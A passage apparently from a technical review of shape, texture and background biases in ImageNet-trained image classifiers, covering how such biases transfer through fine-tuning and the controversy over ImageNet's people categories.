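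The edits differ in strength, which weakens comparisons between columns. In the researchers' measurements on 800 pictures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Losing four-fifths of one cue would probably hurt performance more than losing half of another, whichever cue the network relied on more. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, and they show that the standard ResNet-50 did worse than people in every case, including when the texture was smoothed.

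Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, made shape versions of pictures with a much more thorough smoothing process, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. After thousands of steps, a picture has clear outlines and almost no surface detail. To make texture versions, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a random piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 98.9% of the originals, 84.8% of the texture versions and 32.6% of the shape versions.

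This is nearly the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found for a similar network. The stronger smoothing may explain the low score on shape. The high score on texture is harder to explain, because the 32 cells are about as large on average as the squares of a 6 × 6 grid. The networks and pictures differed, but it is unclear whether that could produce so large a gap.

Heinert and colleagues ranked 43 classifiers by shape bias, and the result largely agreed with the cue-conflict ranking. They scaled each cue's accuracy by its average over all the classifiers, so a "texture-biased" network in their study leans towards texture more than the group does. On this scale, where 0.5 separates texture bias from shape bias, ResNet-101 scored 0.36 and a large ConvNeXt scored 0.56.

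### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues argue that the edits by Burgert and colleagues don't fully deal with fine-scale texture and that the results are still ratios. The second objection is fairly weak because Burgert and colleagues also report accuracy on the original pictures, so readers can calculate the absolute figures.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue on its own. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten of these, such as clock and hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. For each picture, the researchers find the position r of the correct category in the network's ranking of its possible answers. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r over the N pictures that show it:

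sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2 and a correct hundredth guess as 1/100. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. A standard ImageNet ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

On this measure ResNet-50 has almost no preference. But the test never makes a network choose between cues, and its shapes and textures belong to different objects. A score near 0.5 means that the network recognises isolated shapes, such as clocks, about as well as patches of texture, such as strawberry. It doesn't show which cue the network uses when a photograph contains both. Across all the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the first guess was right for 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, so texture still had a modest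 advantage.

The separate scores are more useful than the new ratio. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. Adversarially trained networks, which often transfer better than ordinary ones, show a strong shape bias on the cue-conflict test. But Kim and colleagues found from the separate scores that adversarial training had not made these networks more sensitive to either cue.

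### Parts and whole objects

Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test whether networks recognise how a whole animal fits together, rather than only parts such as an ear. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network can tell the animals apart only by how the pieces are arranged. A network scores a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed for about one pair in 81.

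ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained with labels solved 23.6%, and a SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained on captioned pictures, solved 77.8%. The two transformers have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. BagNets solved between 1% and 6%, which suggests that the joins between pieces don't reveal the answer.

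Training on stylised images, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference on the anagrams. Maps of which pixels mattered show that a ResNet-50 trained this way still relied on small fragments of the object, which may explain why. However, some low scores may reflect an unfamiliar style, because the anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background.

### How much of the texture claim survives

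The evidence supports a narrower version of the 2018 claim. When shape and texture conflict, older convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training classify by texture far more often than people do, even if the original test exaggerates the difference. These networks also make little use of an object's overall arrangement. The evidence does not support the broader belief that they ignore shape, because they respond strongly to local shapes and their frozen features contain more shape information than their classifications show.

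Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism in transformers, and shape bias hardly changed (20.2%, against 23.2% for the original), which suggests that texture bias does not depend on convolution. Changes in training had a much larger effect. Two ResNet-50s trained on the same 1,000 categories can therefore use very different cues, so an engineer who downloads ImageNet weights should look at the training recipe as well as the architecture.

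### Backgrounds

Some useful cues lie outside the object, such as the anglers in ImageNet's pictures of fish. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on such cues. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad groups, including dogs, birds, fish and vehicles, then cut out the objects and put them on new backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the missing object's group about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

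The main measure compares accuracy on two sets of edited pictures. In one, each object sits on a background from another picture of its own group, such as a fish on the background from another fish picture. In the other, the background comes from a random group. Both sets involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on the first set and 76.3% on the second. Across five ImageNet networks, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points.

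Xiao and colleagues also ran a worst-case search. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network name the background's group instead of the object's. Because they picked the backgrounds to cause errors, this figure doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on only the nine groups had a gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the version trained on ImageNet. The researchers tested whether ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of pictures explained the difference by varying both in a preliminary experiment, and found no evidence for either explanation.

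Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 63% to 89%. Li cut out eight kinds of object from the COCO dataset and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li used half the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested the other half on it with new photographs. This guards against choosing a pairing that is hard only for particular networks or pictures.

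Average accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one. These figures cover 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half. Li left out the other six because pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds had noticeably changed how many correct answers those classifiers gave.

The 6.6-point drop for the hardest pairing is measured against a random pairing, and random backgrounds already lower accuracy. Compared with the same objects on plain grey, the hardest pairing lowered the accuracy of the classifiers used to select it by about 17 points on average, and the easiest lowered it by 2.5.

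Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused the largest losses. Without those objects and backgrounds, the drop on new photographs was only about 3 points. Rarity alone cannot explain the pattern, because although the sea appears in 2% of COCO pictures with trucks, a building appears in 37% of those with airplanes.

Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy generally lost more, which agrees with Xiao's finding that better networks are less affected by changed backgrounds. The 15 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k lost 7.2 points relative to the average of all combinations, compared with 4.6 for five trained on additional data. These groups also differ in architecture and accuracy, so the additional data may not explain the smaller loss. All of Li's pictures are composites, and natural photographs of the same combinations could give different results.

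Models that are better at recognizing whole objects also appear to rely less on the background. Across Doshi's 86 models, a measure of reliance on the object rather than its background correlated at 0.76 with the anagram score, but at only 0.32 with shape bias.

### Transfer after a change of cues

Few experiments test whether an encoder with different cue preferences transfers better. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for object detection, using four versions of ResNet-50 as the encoder of a standard detector for PASCAL VOC.

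| Training of the encoder | ImageNet accuracy | PASCAL detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Adding stylised pictures to the training set improved detection by 3 to 4 points. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to shape, since a detector has to draw a box around the whole object. But training on stylised pictures alone gave a shape bias of 81% and did not improve detection over ordinary ImageNet weights. The combined training set had twice as many pictures, and the networks trained on it started from ImageNet weights, so greater variety or longer training could also explain the gain. Still, the network trained only on stylised pictures matched the ordinary one in detection despite being 16 points worse on ImageNet, so its features suited detection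 better than its ImageNet score would suggest.

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared two ImageNet-trained networks on six small datasets, keeping the features frozen and training only a new output layer. One network was a standard ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The other was a version whose filters sample pixels further apart, which earlier work had found makes a network rely more on shape.

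| Target dataset | Standard encoder | Shape-biased encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 45.0 |

The shape-biased encoder did slightly to moderately better on drawings, silhouettes and signs, and far worse on dog breeds. The result on breeds fits the idea that telling them apart requires attention to coats. But the dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the encoder could also have done worse on them because it was simply worse at ImageNet overall. Sawada and colleagues don't report its ImageNet accuracy.

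Their second experiment changed less, keeping the standard network's weights and widening the spacing only in its pooling layers, which have no weights to learn. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches, 1.6 on anime faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dogs. These results are a weak test of whether shape bias helps, because the researchers did not measure how the change affected shape bias, and altering a trained network can damage its features in other ways.

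Sawada and colleagues also propose a way to predict which datasets would benefit from a shape-biased encoder. They smooth out the fine detail in each picture and score how similar the result is to the original. Sketches score 0.999 and dog photographs 0.699, and they suggest using a shape-biased encoder for datasets above 0.8. They chose that threshold from the same six datasets, so it needs testing on others.

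Some target tasks depend on texture or colour. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from random weights on satellite and medical images. Smoothing the texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five satellite datasets, and removing colour did the same on most of the medical ones. An encoder that relies mainly on shape could be a poor starting point for such tasks, especially if its weights stay frozen.

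## Whether an encoder's biases survive fine-tuning

A bias in an ImageNet encoder may fade when engineers adapt the encoder to a new task. If the adapted model still has the bias, this is called bias transfer. Some researchers have looked for bias in the encoder's features and others in the adapted model's answers, and the two kinds of test often give different results.

### Associations inside the encoder

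Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and they are usually quicker when flowers share a button with pleasant things than when insects do. For networks, Steed and Caliskan replaced reaction times with the similarity between features. Let A be a set of pleasant pictures and B a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a picture w is

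s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is 1 if two feature vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For flowers X and insects Y, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both)

A positive d means the network shares the human association. The two networks, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both learned from ImageNet-1k pictures without labels. iGPT is a transformer that predicts the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 is a successor to SimCLR. The table shows seven of the tests, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

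| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men and career, women and family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men and science, women and liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White people and tools, Black people and weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
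| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| White people pleasant, Black people unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

Eight of the 15 human biases tested appeared in at least one of the two networks. Steed and Caliskan counted any result with p below 0.1, which is lenient for 30 tests, but all eight also pass the usual threshold of 0.05 in at least one network. Two of the eight come from nearly identical tests, one with older pictures of weapons and tools and the other with newer ones.

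The individual results are less reliable. Many tests used ten or fewer pictures per group, and the networks disagreed on several associations even though they were trained on the same photographs. For iGPT, the test of White and Black people gave −0.62 with 6 pictures per group and 1.16 with a different set of 40. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that bias measured in CLIP models depends strongly on the choice of pre-training dataset.

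Bias measured by cosine similarity in an encoder's features does not establish bias in a downstream model. Cosine similarity combines all the features, whereas a new output layer gives each feature its own weight. A sky classifier may give almost no weight to features that link women with family scenes, and fine-tuning may also change those features. *FairNVT* (2026) points out that a downstream classifier can meet the usual fairness measures while its features still contain a good deal of information about gender or race.

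The association test can also miss bias in a network's output. It found very little significant bias in the features that iGPT uses to choose the next pixel. But when Steed and Caliskan had iGPT complete cropped portraits of ten artificial faces, 52.5% of the completions for women showed a bikini or low-cut top, and 42.5% of those for men showed a suit or other work clothes.

### Why a bias can survive in a linear model

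Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a very simple model to explain how a bias can outlast training on new data. The model multiplies an image x by weights w to get a score and turns the score into a probability with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the correct label y is 0 or 1, the gradient of the training loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) x

The part in brackets is a single number, so each training step adds or subtracts a multiple of x. After any number of steps on target images x_1 to x_n,

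w_end = w_start + c_1 x_1 + … + c_n x_n

for some numbers c_1 to c_n. The change in the weights therefore lies in the span of the target images, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Now take a direction v at right angles to every target image, so that v · x_i = 0 for all of them. Then

w_end · v = w_start · v

and the model responds to v exactly as it did before. If there are fewer target images than numbers in each image, at least one such direction always exists.

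Suppose each image has two numeric features, the amount of fur and the presence of a yellow circle. The source model has weights w = (1, 3), so it responds strongly to circles. No target image contains a circle, so the second feature is always zero.

A target image (2, 0) with label 0 has a score of 2, a 0.88 probability of label 1, and a gradient of 0.88 × (2, 0) = (1.76, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become (0.12, 3). Further training might bring the first weight to −2, but the second stays at 3. A new image (1, 0) then has a score of −2 and a 12% probability of label 1. Adding a circle makes it (1, 1), which raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%. The circle changes the predicted label from 0 to 1, even though nothing in the target data linked circles to either label.

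Fine-tuning would also change the second weight if some target images contained circles. For the image (1, 1) with label 0, the gradient is (0.73, 0.73), so the next step lowers both weights. If circles are equally common under both labels, training pushes the second weight towards zero.

Real networks follow this rule only roughly. Weight decay shrinks every weight, even those that no target image affects, but often slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps would reduce the second weight only from 3 to about 2.85. A deep network also applies the same filters to every image, so training on yellow flowers can alter a filter that responds to yellow edges and thereby change the response to yellow circles.

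In fixed-feature transfer, the engineer discards the old output weights, but the encoder still responds to the circle. If the circle shifts the features in a direction that the new output layer uses to recognise frogs, the model will be more likely to answer "frog".

### An artificial marker in the source images

To test bias transfer in real networks, Salman and colleagues added an artificial marker to some of ImageNet-1k's dog pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to several target datasets whose training images had no marker. Finally, they added the marker to test images and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong, and did the same for a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

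With a frozen encoder, the marker caused more errors on every target dataset. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the effect but did not remove it. Marking more of the source images made the original network more sensitive to the marker, but this trend did not appear after adaptation. A cue may therefore be harmful even if it was rare in the source data.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding the marker at random to target training images from all categories. This fully corrected the bias when they fine-tuned all the weights, but not when they froze the encoder. A likely reason is that the marker changed features that the output layer also needed for the task, so the layer could not ignore the marker without losing accuracy.

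Results from ResNet-18 may overstate how serious the problem usually is. When Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the bias again transferred with frozen features. But after full fine-tuning, all the other architectures seemed more robust than ResNet-18.

### People, faces and tennis balls

Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally. From COCO they built a source dataset in which every dog picture included people and no cat picture did, and a comparison dataset without people. They trained a network on each, then adapted both networks to 485 new pictures each of cats and dogs, also without people. The network from the biased source remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether or not all its weights were fine-tuned. As in the linear example, the target images gave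 training no way to correct the network's reliance on the cue.

The face experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell old faces from young ones. In the biased source dataset, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The comparison dataset had equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. The target datasets contained 10,000 faces, half old and half young. One was all women, one was 80% women and one was 50% women. Age and gender were unrelated in the two mixed datasets, but networks trained on the biased source were still more sensitive to gender than those trained on the balanced one, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning.

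The paper's main text describes one chart as showing results for equal numbers of men and women, but the appendix labels it as the 80% split. The conclusion does not depend on which description is correct, because the appendix also includes results for the even split.

The researchers had exaggerated the bias in the source data for these experiments, but their final tests used ordinary ImageNet. Adding a yellow circle to ImageNet pictures shifted a standard classifier's answers towards "tennis ball", and adding a mesh pattern shifted them towards "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither category, but when Salman and colleagues put the same shapes on CIFAR-10 test pictures, networks adapted from ImageNet gave some answers far more often than others, whether their weights were frozen or fine-tuned. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread its answers almost evenly over the ten categories.

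The mesh had similar effects on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, as did the circle on datasets including aircraft. These results are the most direct evidence that cues from the standard ImageNet weights can survive fine-tuning. They don't show how much harm such cues do in practice, because the researchers chose cues that were easy to overlay and placed them on pictures where they would rarely occur.

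### Fine-tuning with few images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report more encouraging results in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the people in CelebA as men or women, which gave it features strongly tied to gender. They trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 11 other CelebA attributes, with 1,024 pictures for each.

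Bias here is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. For "eyebags", the false positive rate is the share of people without eyebags whom the network labels as having them. The gender-trained network was more biased than the worst of the three controls on 4 of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Gender training made no difference on the other seven.

Three conditions made inherited bias more likely:

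- **Correlation.** The attribute is much more common in one gender, so relying on gender still helps with the new task.
- **Salience.** The attribute is harder to see than gender. To measure this, the researchers trained a network on pictures where the two always went together, then tested which one it had learned.
- **Few images.** For earrings, the bias of the gender-trained network matched that of a control after about 512 fine-tuning pictures. For eyebags, which are less visible and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096.

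The regression behind the first two conditions covers only 22 cases. Its coefficients were 2.19 for correlation (95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (95% interval 0.27 to 2.34), so the direction of each effect is much clearer than its size.

On small datasets, a network trained from random weights was less biased than the pre-trained ones but also much less accurate. With all of CelebA's roughly 130,000 training pictures, the three kinds of network had about the same accuracy and bias.

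Fine-tuning on more images does not always help. In another test, Wang and Russakovsky selected COCO images in which the objects strongly indicated the person's gender. Increasing the number of fine-tuning images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between a gender-trained network and a control. They suggest that gender predicted the objects in this dataset so well that further training did not reduce the network's reliance on it.

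### Changing the fine-tuning data

Since the target data can reinforce a bias, Wang and Russakovsky tried changing those data instead of the encoder. They built versions of the eyebags task that varied the share of women among people with eyebags, but kept that share at 20% in the test pictures. The encoder was MoCo, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k without labels. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random picture with eyebags than to a random one without.

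| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new pictures | Bias, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

When the share of women was 20%, the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Replacing some pictures to raise that share to 40% nearly removed the gap and lowered AUC by about 0.03.

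Reweighting needs no new pictures. It makes each picture from the rarer group count for more in the training loss. If 20 women and 80 men have eyebags, giving each of those women a weight u makes their share

20u / (20u + 80)

which reaches 40% when u is about 2.7. In the experiment, reweighting helped less than new pictures, perhaps because counting the same few women more heavily adds no variety.

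On COCO, with 5,000 fine-tuning pictures, the trends were noisier. For chairs, an encoder trained on Places had a bias of −0.024, and raising the share of women from 20% to 40% brought it to −0.002 with no loss of AUC. These repairs address the total bias in the finished model, but they don't show how much of it came from the encoder, because the original target data also linked the objects with gender.

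### Groups that the source data left out

An encoder may also have been trained on too few images of some kind of person or object. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this by splitting categories in two. For example, they split light hair into blond and brown, trained one network to recognise only blond hair and another only brown, then fine-tuned both on light hair. They did the same for 11 other pairs of attributes.

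After fine-tuning on 128 images split evenly between the two types, a network that had missed one type in pre-training had an AUC 0.124 lower on that type than a network that had learned it. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036. In a harder version, the missed type made up only 10% of the positive examples. Raising its share to 30% closed the gap in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 with 1,024.

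They also tested the idea on household objects from Dollar Street, where ImageNet's geographic gaps could matter. They fine-tuned on 128 pictures, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street. An encoder trained on the more geographically varied GeoDE included the right object in its top five predictions for 13.1% of Dollar Street pictures, compared with 8.4% for an ImageNet encoder. The ImageNet encoder's score rose to 21.7% when Dollar Street pictures made up 20% of the fine-tuning set.

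That is a large gain from about 13 extra local pictures, but the scores are strangely low. The task had 15 objects, so five different random guesses would include the right one a third of the time. Unless the networks' predictions could include other objects, every result was worse than chance. Also, only the ImageNet encoder got the extra Dollar Street pictures, and the GeoDE encoder might have improved with them too.

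### Encoders trained with and without labels

Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how similar each encoder's features were for pairs of picture sets, such as cars alone and cars with a man. They ranked the pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning, and called the correlation between the two rankings the Bias Transfer Score. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning left the order unchanged.

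| Encoder | Pre-training | After COCO | After Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | full ImageNet, labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet-1k, no labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo) | ImageNet-1k, no labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| CLIP transformer | 400 million captioned pictures | 0.87 | 0.65 |

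Ranjit and colleagues conclude that encoders trained with labels on large datasets are more likely to keep their biases than encoders trained without labels. The evidence for this is weak. MoCo and SimCLR were both trained without labels, but MoCo kept little of its original order, while SimCLR kept about as much as the ordinary ResNet-50. Each score is also based on only a few pairs.

The score can be misleading because it depends only on the order of the similarities. If similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 became 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the score would be 1 even though the differences had almost disappeared. A low score doesn't mean less bias either, since fine-tuning may have replaced the old associations with new ones.

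Association tests on the same encoders found that fine-tuning can introduce a bias. The ordinary ResNet-50 showed no significant tendency to link men with cars and women with fashion before fine-tuning (0.107), but did afterwards (0.372). After fine-tuning on Open Images, all six encoders had this association. Removing the association from the source encoder would not have been enough, because the target pictures could supply it.

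### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Even when an encoder is frozen, its biases don't always carry over predictably to the system built on it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten frozen CLIP encoders to the same frozen language model and trained only a two-layer connector between them. They compared bias in each encoder with bias in the complete system's captions and answers about pictures. None of the 28 comparisons showed a significant correlation, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

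With only ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Ramos and colleagues also suggest why the link might be weak. The average similarity between the feature spaces of different encoders was 0.940 before the connector and 0.994 after it. The connectors were trained on the same large set of pictures to produce suitable input for the same language model, which left less room for differences between encoders. A single output layer trained on a few hundred pictures can do far less to reduce those differences.

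*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much classifiers rely on where things are in a picture. ImageNet encoders passed some of this position bias on to downstream models, but the fine-tuned models still had slightly less of it than models trained from scratch.

A cue can also persist in the encoder without visibly affecting the answers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a vision transformer trained on full ImageNet. Transformers have components called attention heads, which each assign weights to different parts of the picture. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave more than twice as much weight to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, as to the lungs. After the researchers fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of the 123.

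They suggest that fine-tuning preserved this behavior because the printed text indicates the hospital, and some hospitals have more sick patients. But in another transformer of this type, which others had already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, switching off the head changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads along with it also affected both groups about equally.

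Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information. It's also possible that the classifier hardly used the text. They erased the text from the X-rays to see how the head's attention changed, but did not report how the diagnoses changed, which would have helped settle the question.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. The artificial marker experiment fits this explanation, since adding the marker to the target images countered the bias only with full fine-tuning. But freezing layers can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of people in COCO and of tennis balls in CIFAR-10 survived full fine-tuning.

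In those two cases, the target images gave the network little or no exposure to the cue. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the 4,096 that were enough for eyebags, so the number of images matters less if they rarely or never show the cue. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning data for the gender tests always included both men and women, so training could correct the network's response to gender.

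| Cue in the target images | Frozen encoder | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or very rare | bias persisted | bias persisted, more weakly for the marker |
| Present, unrelated to the label | bias persisted | marker bias disappeared, age–gender bias persisted |
| Present, correlated with the label | not tested in these two studies | inherited bias usually faded with more images, but grew in one heavily skewed dataset |

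The age and gender result is the hardest to reconcile, because Salman and colleagues still found inherited bias after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced target faces. The choice of attribute may be one reason. Wang and Russakovsky left out CelebA's "young" label because youth looks different in men and women, so a network may need to treat them differently to judge age. Training length could also matter, since Salman and colleagues list 20 passes through the images in batches of 1,024, or only about 200 weight updates for 10,000 faces.

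### A check for an adapted model

These results suggest a test that doesn't require the source data. Suppose an engineer has fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to sort photographs of a port's catch by species. ImageNet's fish pictures often show anglers, so the engineer suspects that a hand in the picture affects the model's prediction.

1. Train a comparison model on the same target data, either from random weights or from a different kind of pre-training.
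2. Collect about 400 test photographs without hands that both models classify correctly.
3. Make two copies of each, one with a hand pasted beside the fish and one with a plain patch of the same size in the same place.
4. For each model, count how often each edit changes the answer, and note whether the changed answers favour one species.

If the hand changes 12% of the ImageNet model's answers and the patch changes 5%, the hand itself accounts for about 7 percentage points. If the comparison model's figures are 6% and 5%, the hand accounts for 1 point there, and the 6-point difference between the models may come from the encoder. With 400 photographs, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 5 points, so a 6-point difference would be worth following up but not conclusive.

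Gender and age are harder to paste onto a photograph, so the engineer can instead compare error rates between groups on pictures with the same correct label, as Wang and Russakovsky did with false positives. The engineer still needs the comparison model, because the target data alone could cause a gap between groups.

If the check finds a problem, the engineer can unfreeze the encoder and add target photographs in which hands appear equally often with every species. Reweighting is an option only if the dataset already has some photographs with hands. The engineer then needs to test the retrained model on new hands and backgrounds, since it may have learned to ignore only the ones it saw in training.

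Trying another set of pre-trained weights is also worthwhile. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared training choices and debiasing methods on seven image datasets. The choice of weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and the learning rate affected fairness more than the network's depth did. Many specialised debiasing methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures often improved both accuracy and fairness.

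## Filtering and rebalancing ImageNet's categories of people

Repairing the fine-tuning data helps only one application at a time. Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet team instead tried to correct the source dataset, beginning with the 2,832 categories of people in full ImageNet. They filtered out nearly all of these categories and designed a tool to balance the pictures in the rest by gender, skin colour or age. This work could have only a limited effect on the encoders that most engineers use, because those are trained on ImageNet-1k, which contains only three of the 2,832 categories.

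### The critics and the ImageNet team

In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford, who studies AI and society, and the artist Trevor Paglen described pictures of a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser", a man drinking beer labeled "alcoholic", and a woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob". They also trained a network on only the people categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which category the network assigned.

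Crawford and Paglen argued that there was no easy technical fix for ImageNet's categories of people, whether by deleting offensive terms or by equalising skin tones. ImageNet treats every noun as something visible, so it has a category for debtors and separate ones for assistant and associate professors, even though a photograph of a person can't show debt or academic rank. Crawford and Paglen compared this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

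On 17 September 2019, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove more than half of the people categories. By Yang and colleagues' account, their project had begun on 1 September 2018. They had blocked downloads of full ImageNet in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August, and they stated that they had initiated and carried out the research alone. The announcement looked like a response to ImageNet Roulette because it came five days after an exhibition that included ImageNet Roulette opened in Milan.

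Given these dates, the exhibition cannot have caused the project, although publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement. A Princeton University article, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, acknowledges that ImageNet Roulette drew more attention to the problem. The two groups had also been in contact, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky of the ImageNet team in their essay.

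Crawford and Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they welcomed the removal as a first step but disagreed with the team about how much "technical de-biasing" could achieve. In their essay, they also pointed out that when datasets were taken offline, companies and researchers still had copies, but outsiders could no longer trace a system's biases back to its training data.

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Michael Lyons criticized the essay and the exhibitions. He had helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of facial expressions that Crawford and Paglen used as an example.

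In *Large image datasets*, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane examined the photographs in ImageNet-1k and asked whether the people in them had consented. In categories such as bikini and miniskirt, they found 62 pictures that were pornographic or voyeuristic or showed exposed private parts. With reverse image search, they could easily identify people in such pictures, including teachers and medical professionals.

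Prabhu and Birhane supported the removal of offensive categories but wanted these pictures removed too. They also suggested blurring faces, or replacing pictures with new ones of people who had consented and been paid. They worried that only wealthy institutions could afford the new pictures, and that most of the people in them would be poor.

### Removing offensive and sensitive categories

The ImageNet team filtered the categories twice, first by the meaning of the word and then by how easily people could picture it.

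| Step | Categories removed | Images removed | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Hard to picture (score below 4) | 1,081 | 443,547 | 158 | 133,697 |

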